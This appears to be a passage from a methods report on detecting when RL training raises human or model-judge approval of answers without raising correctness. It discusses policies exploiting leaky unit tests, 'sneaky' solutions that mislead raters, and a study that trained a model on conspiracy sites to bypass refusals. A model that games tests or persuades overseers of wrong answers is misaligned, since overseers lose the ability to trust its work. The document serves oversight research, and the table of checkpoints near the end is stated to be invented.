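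| Unit tests | Programs that break only on untested inputs | Programs that differ from a needlessly specific expected output |
| Exact match with a reference answer | Lucky guesses and right results from wrong reasoning | Answers in an unexpected format, or to an ambiguous question |
| Machine-checked proof | Proofs of a statement that does not express the intended claim | True claims that the policy could not prove formally |

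Experience and time do not make a panel reliable. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed model-written code. They could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes per answer, yet they caught far fewer planted bugs than language models did. The researchers attribute this to short reviews, missing knowledge of particular software libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs.

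Panel errors are especially harmful if they resemble the raters' errors. A policy that learns to persuade raters may then persuade the panel too, and the correctness curve will rise with the approval curve. To test for this, an evaluator can mix answers with planted errors into the panel's work and count how many the panel misses. McAleese and colleagues planted errors in code by paying contractors to add subtle bugs to model-written programs, so they knew where the errors were. The number missed is only a rough guide, because those planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe than the natural bugs that raters had already caught.

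Unit tests vary widely in how many wrong programs they accept. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, found that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests in earlier datasets were wrong. In their own dataset, which added generated tests, the share was 4%. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports 589 faulty programs that even the official tests of AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted. By contrast, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports that the full official tests rejected only four of 216 program repairs that had passed a benchmark's tests.

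Sometimes the tests do not run at all. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a verification step that loaded programs without calling their tests, and so passed 252 buggy programs that all failed once the tests ran. Running a few programs that are certain to fail would have revealed the fault in minutes.

Stricter tests can introduce the opposite error by failing correct programs. In *AuraForge* (2026), human-written security tests failed 12.7% of secure solutions on a set of 82 tasks, while automatically written tests failed 3.1%. A single needlessly exact value in a test is enough to fail a correct program. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined 2,821 cases in which a program passed a task's original tests (about three per task) but failed a much larger set of extra tests. By a weighted count, only 47.57% of these cases were confirmed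 bugs. An evaluator who treated the extra tests as infallible would have counted about twice as many wrongly accepted programs as were confirmed.

Zhang also points out that a wrong program that passes a weak test passes it every time, so errors in tests do not average out. If the policy starts writing that program more often, measured correctness rises although true correctness does not. Zhang saw no such rise in 400 steps with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but it may occur in longer runs or with more capable models.

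Matching answers to a reference is quick and consistent, but the reference may be disputable. Wang had reviewers read 220 answers that a model judge had accepted but that were wrong according to the gold label. Four of them followed a plain reading of the problem that differed from the one behind the reference answer. Multiple-choice questions have a different weakness, because a policy that guesses between two options will be right half the time.

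Machine checking leaves very little doubt that a proof establishes its formal statement, but the statement itself may be wrong. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for formally verified software, lists specifications that no program can satisfy, specifications that contradict one another, and reference programs that fail their own specifications. All of these can survive automatic checks and human review, so the benchmark lets an AI agent submit a machine-checked proof that a specification is defective. If raters judge an explanation in ordinary language, someone must also confirm that it makes the same claim as the formal statement.

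The best gold label is one whose errors differ from the raters' errors and stay constant during training. If the label's error rate changes, it creates a false trend in measured correctness, whereas a constant error rate shifts the whole curve. Suppose 60% of answers are right at every checkpoint, but the label marks 2% of those right answers as wrong early in training and 10% later. Measured correctness then falls from 58.8% to 54%. To detect such a change, someone should read a sample of passed and failed answers from both the first and the last checkpoint.

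### Keeping the gold set separate

Training should use neither the evaluation questions nor their gold labels. For programming tasks, the gold tests should also differ from the tests that supply the reward, because a policy that learns to exploit the reward tests would otherwise seem to be improving. Questions about the same story, or variants of the same problem, should be kept together in either the training set or the evaluation set.

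Information can also leak through the developers' decisions. If they choose a checkpoint or adjust the recipe according to the gold curve, the result will look too good, as the peak in the Autorubric run probably did. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true correctness of 60%, and the team measures each on 200 questions, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten measurements would on average be about 5 points too high. Using the same questions for every checkpoint reduces this effect but does not remove it.

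A team that uses its gold set to choose a checkpoint needs a second set of questions that nobody has used for any decision. It should test the chosen checkpoint on this set once and report the result. If it then chooses a different checkpoint, the second set has also become part of the selection.

### False movements in the correctness curve

A program usually extracts the policy's final answer before comparing it with the gold label. The policies in Wang's study had learned to put the final answer after four hash signs, and the original label required that marker. During training, some policies stopped using it because the reward did not depend on format. One run scored 0.01 under this strict label, although its accuracy had not fallen under a more lenient label that took the last number in the answer when the marker was missing. Wang had saved the answers and could rescore them.

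The lenient label was also sometimes wrong. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge accepted but the label marked incorrect, 50 from each of six pairings of policy and judge. Seventeen (5.7%) were correct. In each case, the correct result came first and another number followed, as in "240 oysters in 2 hours".

Twelve of the 17 errors came from one pairing, the larger policy with the strongest judge, probably because this policy gave many right answers and the judge accepted fewer of the wrong ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right and the parser misreads 12 of them as wrong. A judge that accepts 90% of right answers will accept about 11 of those 12. If it also accepts 40 of the 400 wrong answers, about a fifth of the apparent false approvals are parser errors. If it accepts 200, the share is about one in twenty. The same would apply to human raters, so label errors matter most when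 raters are good. The evaluator should read a sample of answers that raters accepted and the label rejected, separately for each run and for early and late checkpoints.

The way the policy generates answers can also change the accuracy curve. At a *temperature* of 1, the policy picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, while in *greedy decoding* it always picks the most probable one. After 50 training steps with a medium-sized judge, accuracy at temperature 1 had risen by 0.13 for Wang's smaller policy and 0.23 for the larger one. Their greedy accuracy had changed by only 0.004 and 0.035, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

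Wang attributes the difference to *sharpening*, meaning that training made the policies more likely to give the answers they already favored. If a policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and each wrong answer less often, greedy decoding may already find the right one. Raising its probability to 80% then doubles accuracy at temperature 1 on that problem but leaves the greedy answer unchanged. The figures fit this account, since accuracy at temperature 1 rose to about 0.28 and 0.57, close to the greedy accuracy of 0.31 and 0.58 before training. Sharpening also occurred when Wang rewarded correct answers directly, so it was not a sign that the policies were exploiting the judge.

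Sharpening helps people who use the model at temperature 1, because they get more right answers, but it is weak evidence that the policy can solve new problems. The evaluator should fix the temperature before the study, preferably at the setting users will have, and have raters judge the same sampled answers that are scored against the gold labels. If correctness were measured on greedy answers instead, the approval and correctness curves would describe different answers. A separate greedy test on the gold questions needs no raters and can show whether a rise in correctness is mostly sharpening.

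A limit on answer length can have a similar effect. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, about 82% of the change in accuracy came from how often the models finished before the limit. On problems where a trained model did better at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but the starting models reached 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. Yang recommends a limit at least as high as the one used in training.

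Even then, the evaluator should record how many answers hit the limit at each checkpoint. One of Wang's judges accepted 97% of the cut-off answers labeled wrong. Those answers count as false approvals, although some might have been right if the policy had finished them.

### Spacing the checkpoints

Spacing checkpoints equally by training step is the simplest choice, and it matches the way developers stop or restart a run. Wang tested the policies more often in the first 50 steps than later, which is sensible because the judge can weaken while training still seems to be going well. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, the judge had lost 30% of its initial ability to reject wrong answers before accuracy on the training problems peaked.

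Equal steps are less suitable for comparing runs that change at different speeds. In the first stage of Wang's study, a weak judge was fooled about 3 to 4.5 times sooner than a strong one when measured in steps, but only about 2.5 times sooner when measured in KL divergence. The square root of KL divergence is a reasonable alternative scale. It gives nearly the same spacing as equal steps when there is no KL penalty, but with a penalty the policy may settle at a certain distance from the starting model, where checkpoints at equal steps would bunch together.

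For a run that ends at 100 nats, five checkpoints spaced equally in the square root of KL divergence would fall at 0, 6.25, 25, 56.25 and 100 nats. Spacing them equally in KL divergence itself would leave no checkpoint between 0 and 25 nats. In the two pairings for which Wang gives the figures, the judge reached the 30% mark within that range, at about 5 to 7 nats in one and 14 to 16 in the other.

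Training reward is a poor basis for spacing checkpoints, although recording it takes no extra work. It fluctuates, so several checkpoints may have the same reward, and a long plateau would get no checkpoints even if the answers were still changing. A sudden rise in reward is still a good reason to add a checkpoint.

The most economical plan is to save checkpoints often and have people rate only a few. In a run of 160 steps with a checkpoint every ten, for example, the evaluator computes correctness and KL divergence for all 17 checkpoints, but raters first see answers only from steps 0, 40, 80, 120 and 160. If the approval gap widens between steps 40 and 80, they rate step 60, and then step 50 or 70. Rating seven checkpoints thus locates the change to within ten steps, provided that the gap widens only once and the ratings are precise enough to show it. Because the additional checkpoints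 are chosen where the first ratings looked suspicious, the evaluator should confirm the result with fresh answers.

The evaluator should also save the answers and their KL divergence. Answers take up far less space than model weights, and the evaluator can use them to correct a faulty label later. Eight of Wang's runs recorded KL divergence only for greedy answers, so they could not be included in the later comparison, which used sampled answers.

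### A control run and several seeds

If approval rises while correctness stays flat, a control run with the gold label as the reward, like Wang's, helps show whether the original reward or the rest of the recipe caused this. The control run should use the same starting model, training questions and settings. Its gold labels must be for the training questions, so that the evaluation set stays separate.

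Raters should judge the control's answers too. If they also accept more of the control's wrong answers, the original reward is not the only cause of false approval. Kirchner and colleagues found that people became worse at checking a policy's answers even though it was rewarded for correctness, so the control's answers may also become harder to judge.

Zhang used a similar comparison for programming, with five pairs of runs that differed only in the tests used to compute the reward. The weaker tests added 8.37 percentage points of undeserved reward, but the runs with stricter tests finished only 0.20 points ahead on new tasks. With 95% confidence, their advantage was no more than 0.75 points. The faulty reward therefore did little measurable damage to correctness at that scale, which Zhang could not have established from the training reward alone.

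A study needs runs with different random seeds because adding questions does not remove the variation between runs. In one of Wang's pairings, a single run gained as much as 0.085 in accuracy, while the average over four runs never gained more than 0.030. With the gold reward, one run of the smaller policy gained 0.052 and the other lost 0.008. Three to five seeds are a sensible minimum for a claim about a training recipe, and the uncertainty estimate should reflect the number of runs as well as the number of answers.

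If the budget covers human ratings for only one run, the evaluator can still measure reward, correctness and KL divergence in the others to see whether the rated run is typical. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs other seeds less, because the decision depends on what happened in that model's run.

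## Collecting human judgments that can be compared across checkpoints

When people judge the saved answers, a change in their verdicts between checkpoints should come from the answers, but it can also come from the raters, who learn, get tired and differ from one another. The closest published example of how to separate these causes is a study by Kirchner and colleagues, in which people judged solutions from the start, step 3,000 and step 7,000 of a single training run.

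### Three points in a run rewarded for correctness

Their policy was a model from the GPT-4 family that they had lightly trained on mathematical writing, including human proofs. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not favor solutions that people find convincing.

The human test used one right and one wrong solution to each problem, selected from 128 that a checkpoint generated. Seventy-five contractors had 45 seconds to mark each solution "True" or "False" and guessed if time ran out. The data collection also covered models trained with another method and produced 15,983 judgments in total, a little over 200 per person.

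The contractors reliably told right solutions from wrong ones at the start of training. Their accuracy and speed later declined, and the decline was greatest on problems the policy could not reliably solve. The paper plots this decline without stating the values, but according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones.

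Lower accuracy does not by itself mean that the solutions had become more persuasive. When half of the solutions are right, the raters' accuracy is

(true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

A fall in raters' overall accuracy from 85% to 70% could mean that they went from accepting 15% of the wrong solutions to 45%, perhaps because the errors became more convincing. It could also mean that they went from accepting 85% of the right solutions to 55%, perhaps because right solutions became unreadable. Kirchner and colleagues report only overall accuracy for this run, so either could have happened.

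The contractors' instructions add to the uncertainty. Contractors had to judge the whole solution, but the gold label depended only on the final answer. In the sample task, a pink frog weighs the same as a green toad, and the solution states that "the pink frog is a green toad" before reaching the right total of 260 pounds. The instructions asked for leniency about language, so a contractor should accept this solution. But late in training, many solutions were unintelligible even when the answer was right. A contractor who rejected one of these followed the instructions but was still counted as mistaken. An evaluator can avoid this by asking whether the final answer is right and adding a separate question about the reasoning.

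The starting model also received a prompt with two worked problems, which probably made its solutions tidier. If the later checkpoints did not get the same prompt, part of the difference between the start and step 3,000 comes from the prompt. The comparison between steps 3,000 and 7,000 does not have this problem.

Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped at a less accurate, more legible checkpoint, but they knew of no principled way to choose one. Human judgments at more checkpoints would have given them a basis for the choice. By step 8,000, the solutions were long enough to reach the length limit, and the policy's accuracy dropped sharply.

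### Solutions trained for a small verifier

The same contractors also judged solutions from *checkability training*, in which a small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. The policy is then rewarded for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, but they must actually be correct when it plays the helpful role and incorrect when it plays the sneaky role. The next round begins by training a new verifier on a mixture that includes these solutions.

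Over successive rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's, although the policy now solved many more problems. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always make solutions harder to check. The decline in the other run probably came from a reward that depended only on the final answer.

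Training for checkability led to a smaller gain in accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. According to OpenAI, the method achieved half the improvement that came from rewarding correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives final accuracies of 60% for the method and 80% for correctness alone, which together with OpenAI's statement implies a starting accuracy of about 40%.

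Kim and Lee found a larger loss with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training for correctness raised its accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, but a method similar to checkability training reached only 22.3%. They avoided the loss by training one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form, which kept accuracy at 56.9%. They suggest the loss may also arise because the policy has no room to reason before it writes its proof. Their results support the finding about accuracy, but the experiment had no human raters, so it does not test whether people can check the solutions more easily.

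### A pilot that confused training with time

Before the main campaign, Kirchner and colleagues ran a pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. Over a month, the contractors judged solutions from each round of training in order, starting with the earliest. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results, and they label the three plots that use this data as potentially flawed.

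Evaluators judged each later round of training in a later week, when they also had more practice. Suppose a round of training makes solutions harder to judge and lowers evaluators' accuracy by five percentage points, while practice raises it by five points. Measured accuracy then stays flat, even though the solutions have become harder to judge. Collecting more judgments in the same order would measure the combined effect more precisely, but would not separate the effect of training from that of practice.

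In the pilot, the contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. This decline may understate how much harder the solutions became to judge if the contractors were learning, or overstate it if they were getting tired. There was no significant change in accuracy across three rounds of a policy trained only to convince the verifier. That could mean that the solutions stayed equally easy to judge, or that practice made up for an increase in difficulty.

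Practice and fatigue can occur together. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026), which had 40 participants in one experiment and 220 in another, people took less time to start their puzzle solutions as the session went on, but their accuracy declined slightly. They were solving problems, not judging answers, but the result is a reason for evaluators not to treat faster verdicts as a sign of better ones.

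Some studies still show outputs to raters in a fixed order. In *Faithful Where You Look* (2026), a study of text in generated videos, two raters judged outputs in six sessions, from the most degraded material to the least. The interface hid which model had produced each output, but a rater could see several versions of the same item across sessions, so the paper calls this work a development calibration, not a fully blind test.

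### Assigning answers to raters

In the main campaign, Kirchner and colleagues assigned solutions at random and gave each contractor equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each checkpoint, so learning and fatigue affected all checkpoints about equally. They also limited each contractor to four hours in total, enough for at most 320 solutions at 45 seconds each.

A rater should see each question only once, because the first answer may help in judging the second. Wen and colleagues followed this rule and did not tell raters which model had written an answer. A rotation makes it possible to keep the rule while using the same questions at every checkpoint. With 250 questions and five checkpoints, for example, the evaluator divides the questions into five sets and the raters into five groups:

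| Rater group | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | step 0 | step 40 | step 80 | step 120 | step 160 |
| B | step 40 | step 80 | step 120 | step 160 | step 0 |
| C | step 80 | step 120 | step 160 | step 0 | step 40 |
| D | step 120 | step 160 | step 0 | step 40 | step 80 |
| E | step 160 | step 0 | step 40 | step 80 | step 120 |

Every rater judges answers from all five checkpoints, and every question appears at all five, so an unusually strict rater or hard question can't distort the comparison much. The software should shuffle the order for each rater. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses a similar rotation to show each format of reasoning both with and without planted errors.

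Even when a checkpoint's name is hidden, a contractor who has read a few solutions from step 7,000 will recognize the next one by its style and may start to accept or reject all of them. This is one reason to withhold feedback, as Kirchner and colleagues did. If raters were told after each verdict whether they had been right, they could work out that a certain style usually goes with right answers and stop checking. They would also learn the policy's typical errors, which people using the model for the first time would not know.

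Kirchner and colleagues excluded four of the 75 contractors because their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from chance. A rater who judges 200 solutions, half of them right, needs about 57% accuracy to pass such a test at the usual 5% level. The rule removes people who click at random, but it can also remove people whom the policy has misled. A rater with 65% accuracy at the first of three checkpoints and 50% at the other two averages 55% and would fail, even though the study is meant to detect this kind of decline. With only four exclusions, the effect was probably small. Screening raters beforehand on answers from outside the run is safer.

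### What balanced samples gain and lose

Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong answers helps most when the policy has become accurate. If 90% of its answers are right, a random sample of 200 contains about 20 wrong ones. If raters accept 30% of wrong answers, the standard error of the measured false positive rate is about 10 percentage points with that sample, compared with 4.6 points with a balanced sample containing 100 wrong answers.

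Balancing also keeps the raters' expectations constant. In random samples, wrong answers become rarer as the policy improves, and raters who notice may become more trusting. That would raise the false positive rate even if the wrong answers were no more convincing than before. However, real users see the policy's natural mix of answers and may be less suspicious than raters who find errors in half of what they read.

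The approval rate in a balanced sample is the average of the true and false positive rates, so it does not show what share of the policy's ordinary answers people would accept. An evaluator can estimate that share from the two rates and the policy's correctness rate if the sampled answers are representative of the policy's right and wrong answers.

Kirchner and colleagues took at most one right and one wrong solution per problem, so the share of wrong answers that raters accept in their sample may differ from the share they would accept among all the policy's wrong answers. Suppose the policy solves one problem 98% of the time and another 20% of the time. If it attempts each problem 100 times, it gives 2 wrong answers to the easy problem and 80 to the hard one. If raters accept 20% of the wrong answers to the easy problem and 60% of those to the hard one, they would accept 59% of all the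 wrong answers. A sample with one wrong answer from each problem weights the problems equally and gives 40%.

The contractors' judgment declined most on problems that the policy often got wrong, so the balanced average may understate how much harder the policy's typical errors had become to catch. Weighting each judged answer by the number of answers of its kind among the 128 would correct this. In the example, the wrong answer to the hard problem would then count 40 times as much as the other.

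Balancing also excludes problems for which all 128 solutions were right or all were wrong, about a third of the problems at each stage. The excluded problems include the hardest ones, where raters may be least able to work out the answer themselves. As the policy improves during training, more of the easy problems leave the sample because all 128 solutions are right, while some problems that it had never solved enter. The sample may therefore become harder on average, which could lower raters' accuracy even if the policy's style stayed the same.

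Chance also affects which problems have both correct and incorrect answers. A policy that solves a problem 99% of the time still has a 28% chance of getting all 128 attempts right. To keep the set of problems the same, an evaluator can compare checkpoints only on problems that have both kinds of answer at every checkpoint. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves even fewer problems. A separate random sample of answers, even a small one, can show how raters treat the problems that balancing excludes.

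### Time limits and outside help

If answers get longer over training, a fixed time limit makes the rater's task harder at later checkpoints. A rater who reads 240 words a minute can read 180 words in 45 seconds. That is enough to read a 150-word solution once, but less than half of a 450-word one. In Kirchner and colleagues' run, the policy began solving each problem in several ways, so the contractors had less time for each step.

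Longer answers take more time to read, and they may also lead raters to disagree more. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people how they look for errors in a model's reasoning. Many described long reasoning as repetitive and poorly structured, and found it hard to get a clear picture of the argument. Some examined the initial plan, while others focused on key assumptions or places where the model repeated itself. Raters with little time may therefore reach different judgments because they checked different parts of the same answer.

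An evaluator who wants to know how well users in a hurry judge answers does not need to correct for length, because those users also have less time per step when answers get longer. But results under a fixed time limit do not distinguish answers that mislead raters from answers they could not finish reading. To separate these cases, the evaluator can give raters much longer on a random subset of answers, such as three minutes instead of 45 seconds. If the difference between checkpoints disappears with the longer limit, lack of time was the main cause. If raters still accept more of the later checkpoint's wrong answers, those answers are more convincing even to raters who have time to read them properly.

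Raters should record a best guess when time runs out, as in Kirchner and colleagues' instructions. Discarding unfinished tasks would remove more answers at checkpoints with long answers, leaving the ones that are easier to judge. Recording which verdicts came at the last moment is also useful.

The instructions prohibited scratch paper, calculators, ChatGPT and the internet. Banning these aids makes the conditions more equal but less realistic, since participants in *When the Chain Breaks* said they searched the web and used outside information to check reasoning. For a study of human approval, the ban on language models matters most. A rater who pastes answers into a chatbot may report the chatbot's verdict, and the approval curve may then change because the chatbot changed. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their programming interface to prevent this, although a rater can still photograph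 the screen.

### Verdicts and confidence

Asking raters to judge each answer true or false is quick and gives an approval rate directly, but it doesn't distinguish raters who are sure from those who are guessing. If raters accept wrong answers doubtfully early in training and confidently later, the approval rate may not change.

Wen and colleagues asked for confidence in five steps, from 0% to 100%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. Under this rule, "unsure" counts as not approving, so a checkpoint that leaves more people undecided will get a lower approval rate even if nobody has found an error. An evaluator who collects such ratings has to fix the cutoff in advance.

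Payment can distort confidence ratings. In the programming task, raters who reported full confidence earned $9 if their verdict was correct and $1 if it was wrong. Those who reported 75% confidence earned $4 or $2 respectively, and those who answered "unsure" always earned $2. A rater who thinks a verdict has an even chance of being right can therefore expect $5 from reporting full confidence, $3 from reporting 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". The scheme rewards overconfidence, and Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as probabilities.

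A *proper scoring rule* pays people most, on average, when they report what they believe. One example pays 1 − (p − x)², where p is the reported probability that the answer is right, and x is 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. For a rater whose true belief is q, the expected payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²,

which is highest when p equals q. The evaluator should pay such bonuses only after the study, since immediate payment would tell raters whether they had been right.

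*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* asks participants to select the step that contains the error, or to answer "No error" or "I cannot determine". This shows whether people reject a wrong answer for a good reason. A rater who overlooks the false step but dislikes the wording of a correct one would get credit for rejecting the answer in a true-or-false test, but not here. The method suits planted errors because the evaluator knows where they are. For a policy's natural errors, someone first has to find the faulty step, and a long solution may contain several.

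An evaluator who can ask only one question should ask whether the answer is right, since the gold label records the same thing. It is also useful to ask how confident the rater is, because this takes little extra time. Asking raters to locate errors is better kept for a smaller sample, since looking for a faulty step may make them more careful than usual.

### One panel or fresh recruits

If all the checkpoints already exist, one panel can judge their answers together in random order. Each rater's judgments can then be compared across checkpoints, so differences in skill between raters largely cancel out. This is impossible when developers want a warning during a run, because the answers from step 160 do not exist when raters judge those from step 40. The evaluator then has the same problem that arose in Kirchner and colleagues' pilot.

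New evaluators recruited for each checkpoint would have no practice with the policy, but the groups may differ. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) ran four user studies with participants recruited through Prolific and found no major differences in age or education between the groups. But people of the same age and education can still differ in how well they find errors, and a checkpoint study has to detect small changes.

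In both cases, the evaluator can mix answers from the starting model into every session, using questions the raters have not seen. Suppose raters judge the starting model's answers with 85% accuracy in the first session and 80% in the fourth, and judge a new checkpoint's answers with 70% accuracy in the fourth. The drop from 85% to 80% comes from the raters or the conditions, and the remaining ten points come from the new answers. This assumes that fatigue or a change of raters affects accuracy equally for both models' answers, which may not hold if practice helps mainly with the policy's newer style.

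Another advantage of comparing answers within a session is that people rate more consistently within a comparison than across separate ones. For this reason, McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate four reviews of the same program side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. But showing two checkpoints' answers to the same question side by side would break the rule of one exposure, and it would measure which answer people prefer rather than whether they accept each one. Mixing several checkpoints' answers to different questions in one session avoids both problems and keeps much of the benefit.

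For a run that takes weeks, a reasonable compromise is to recruit new raters for each session, have them judge answers from both the starting model and the latest checkpoint, and repeat the whole comparison with a single panel after training. The sessions during the run can give an early warning, and the final comparison can confirm it.

### Persuasion after successive stages of training

Separate research measures whether training changes people's opinions. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model after three successive stages. They first trained it to imitate conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasive texts. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments, and finally applied a form of preference optimization to pairs of more and less persuasive arguments.

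The researchers randomly assigned 835 people to read texts from one of these stages, texts from GPT-4, or neutral statements. Each person gave an opinion on ten political issues before and after reading. Because each stage had a separate group, nobody could compare the models or apply what they had learned about one to another. But differences between people add noise, so this design needs many more participants than one in which each person judges every checkpoint.

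Training on persuasive arguments increased the average change in opinion from 0.103 to 0.178 (d = 0.30, where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations). Preference optimization raised it only to 0.185 (d = 0.03), which could easily be due to chance. Given the group sizes, the 95% interval for this second effect is about −0.18 to 0.24, so preference optimization may have added nothing or most of what the earlier training added. As Dalmiere and colleagues point out, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two stages are equally persuasive. They had not preregistered the study, and the effect of training depended on people's initial opinions.

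The preference pairs came from the same collection as the arguments in the previous stage, so they may have contained little the model had not already learned. The third stage may also have changed the model very little. Measuring the KL divergence between the stages would help distinguish a large change that did not make the model more persuasive from a change too small to matter.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite pattern in conversations with people in Britain. Training open models to imitate successful conversations did not detectably increase persuasion. When a reward model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 replies, people's opinions moved 2.32 percentage points further. The name of a training stage therefore does not reliably predict its effect on people, which depends on the data, the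 baseline and the setting.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the facts, so their work comes closer to comparing approval with correctness. Using the reward model to choose replies lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, whereas imitation raised it by 4.89. They also compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which differed in OpenAI's later training. The newer version was 3.50 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The false claims may not have caused the added persuasion, since telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but not detectably more persuasive.

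These studies measured changes in opinion on political questions, most of which have no correct answer. Someone may accept a well-supported argument and change their mind for good reason, so a larger change in opinion is not an error in the way that approving a wrong sum is. Neither study follows a policy through a reinforcement-learning run, and they are most useful for planning how many participants such a run would need. Dalmiere and colleagues calculated that they needed 731 participants for a 95% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.33. Neighboring checkpoints may differ by much less than that, so comparing them could require many more participants.

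## Computing the measures and reading the curves

Once raters have finished, the evaluator knows whether a rater accepted each answer and whether the answer is correct by the gold label. Suppose 40 of 100 answers at a checkpoint are right, and raters accept 32 of the right answers and 24 of the 60 wrong ones. Correctness is then 0.40 and approval is 0.56. The *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of right answers that raters accept, is 32/40 = 0.80. The *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of wrong answers that they accept, is 24/60 = 0.40.

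### What makes approval rise

Every accepted answer is either right or wrong. If c is correctness, the answers that are right and accepted make up c × TPR of the total, and those that are wrong and accepted make up (1 − c) × FPR. Adding them gives

approval = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for model judges. The equation holds exactly for any kind of rater if all four numbers come from the same answers. Approval can therefore rise because the policy is right more often, because raters accept more of its right answers, or because they accept more of its wrong ones.

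The equation can also take the form

approval = FPR + c × (TPR − FPR).

The difference TPR − FPR is the raters' *discrimination*, also called Youden's J. It is 1 for perfect raters and 0 for raters who accept right and wrong answers equally often. It also determines how much approval changes when correctness changes. With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.40, a ten-point gain in correctness raises approval by only four points. So when raters are fallible, approval and correctness curves that rise at the same rate are not reassuring, because the raters must have become more willing to accept right answers, wrong answers or both.

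### The approval gap and its ceiling

Subtracting correctness from approval gives the approval gap:

gap = (1 − c) × FPR − c × (1 − TPR).

The first term is the share of all answers that raters wrongly accept, and the second is the share they wrongly reject. FPR cannot exceed 1 and the second term cannot be negative, so the gap cannot exceed 1 − c. Zhou states this ceiling for model judges. The gap reaches it only if raters accept every answer.

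The gap can be small even when raters judge poorly, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its approval rate is too high when correctness is below 0.75 and too low when correctness is above 0.75. At 0.75 the gap is zero, although the judge is wrong about 15% of answers.

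The gap can also shrink merely because the policy improves. Another way to write it is

gap = FPR − c × (1 − TPR + FPR),

and since the expression in brackets is never negative, a rise in c can only lower the gap if the two rates stay the same. With the judge in the example, the gap falls from 14 points to 2 as correctness rises from 0.40 to 0.70. If the judge also became easier to fool during that time, and its FPR rose from 0.30 to 0.50, the gap would still fall, from 14 points to 8. An evaluator who watched only the gap would record an improvement.

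### Rebuilding approval from balanced ratings

The equation for approval uses ratings of a balanced sample to calculate how often people would approve answers in the policy's natural mix. TPR and FPR come from the raters, while a program can measure c, the share of correct answers, on any number of answers. If c is 0.90, TPR is 0.80 and FPR is 0.40, approval is 0.60 in the balanced sample and 0.76 in the natural mix.

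This conversion loses little precision. Suppose c is 0.55, TPR is 0.82 and FPR is 0.50. If raters judge 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and a program checks 2,000 answers for correctness, the rebuilt approval rate has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for 200 answers drawn at random. The rebuilt rate is reliable only if the answers raters judge are typical of the policy's right and wrong answers.

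Wen and colleagues used a related method. They drew 200 questions on which the policies before and after training were either both right or both wrong, balancing the two kinds. They then added 50 questions on which only one policy was right, and weighted the ratings to restore the natural proportions.

### Five invented checkpoints

The numbers in this table are invented. The last column gives the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted.

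| Checkpoint | Correctness | TPR | FPR | Approval | Gap | Discrimination | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

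Between checkpoints 0 and 1, only correctness changes, and the gap narrows. At checkpoint 2, correctness and approval are both still rising, and the gap is smaller than at the start, but raters now accept 50% of wrong answers, up from 40%. Of the 7.6-point rise in approval since checkpoint 1, 2.0 points come from the policy's better accuracy, 1.1 from raters accepting right answers more often, and 4.5 from raters accepting wrong answers more often.

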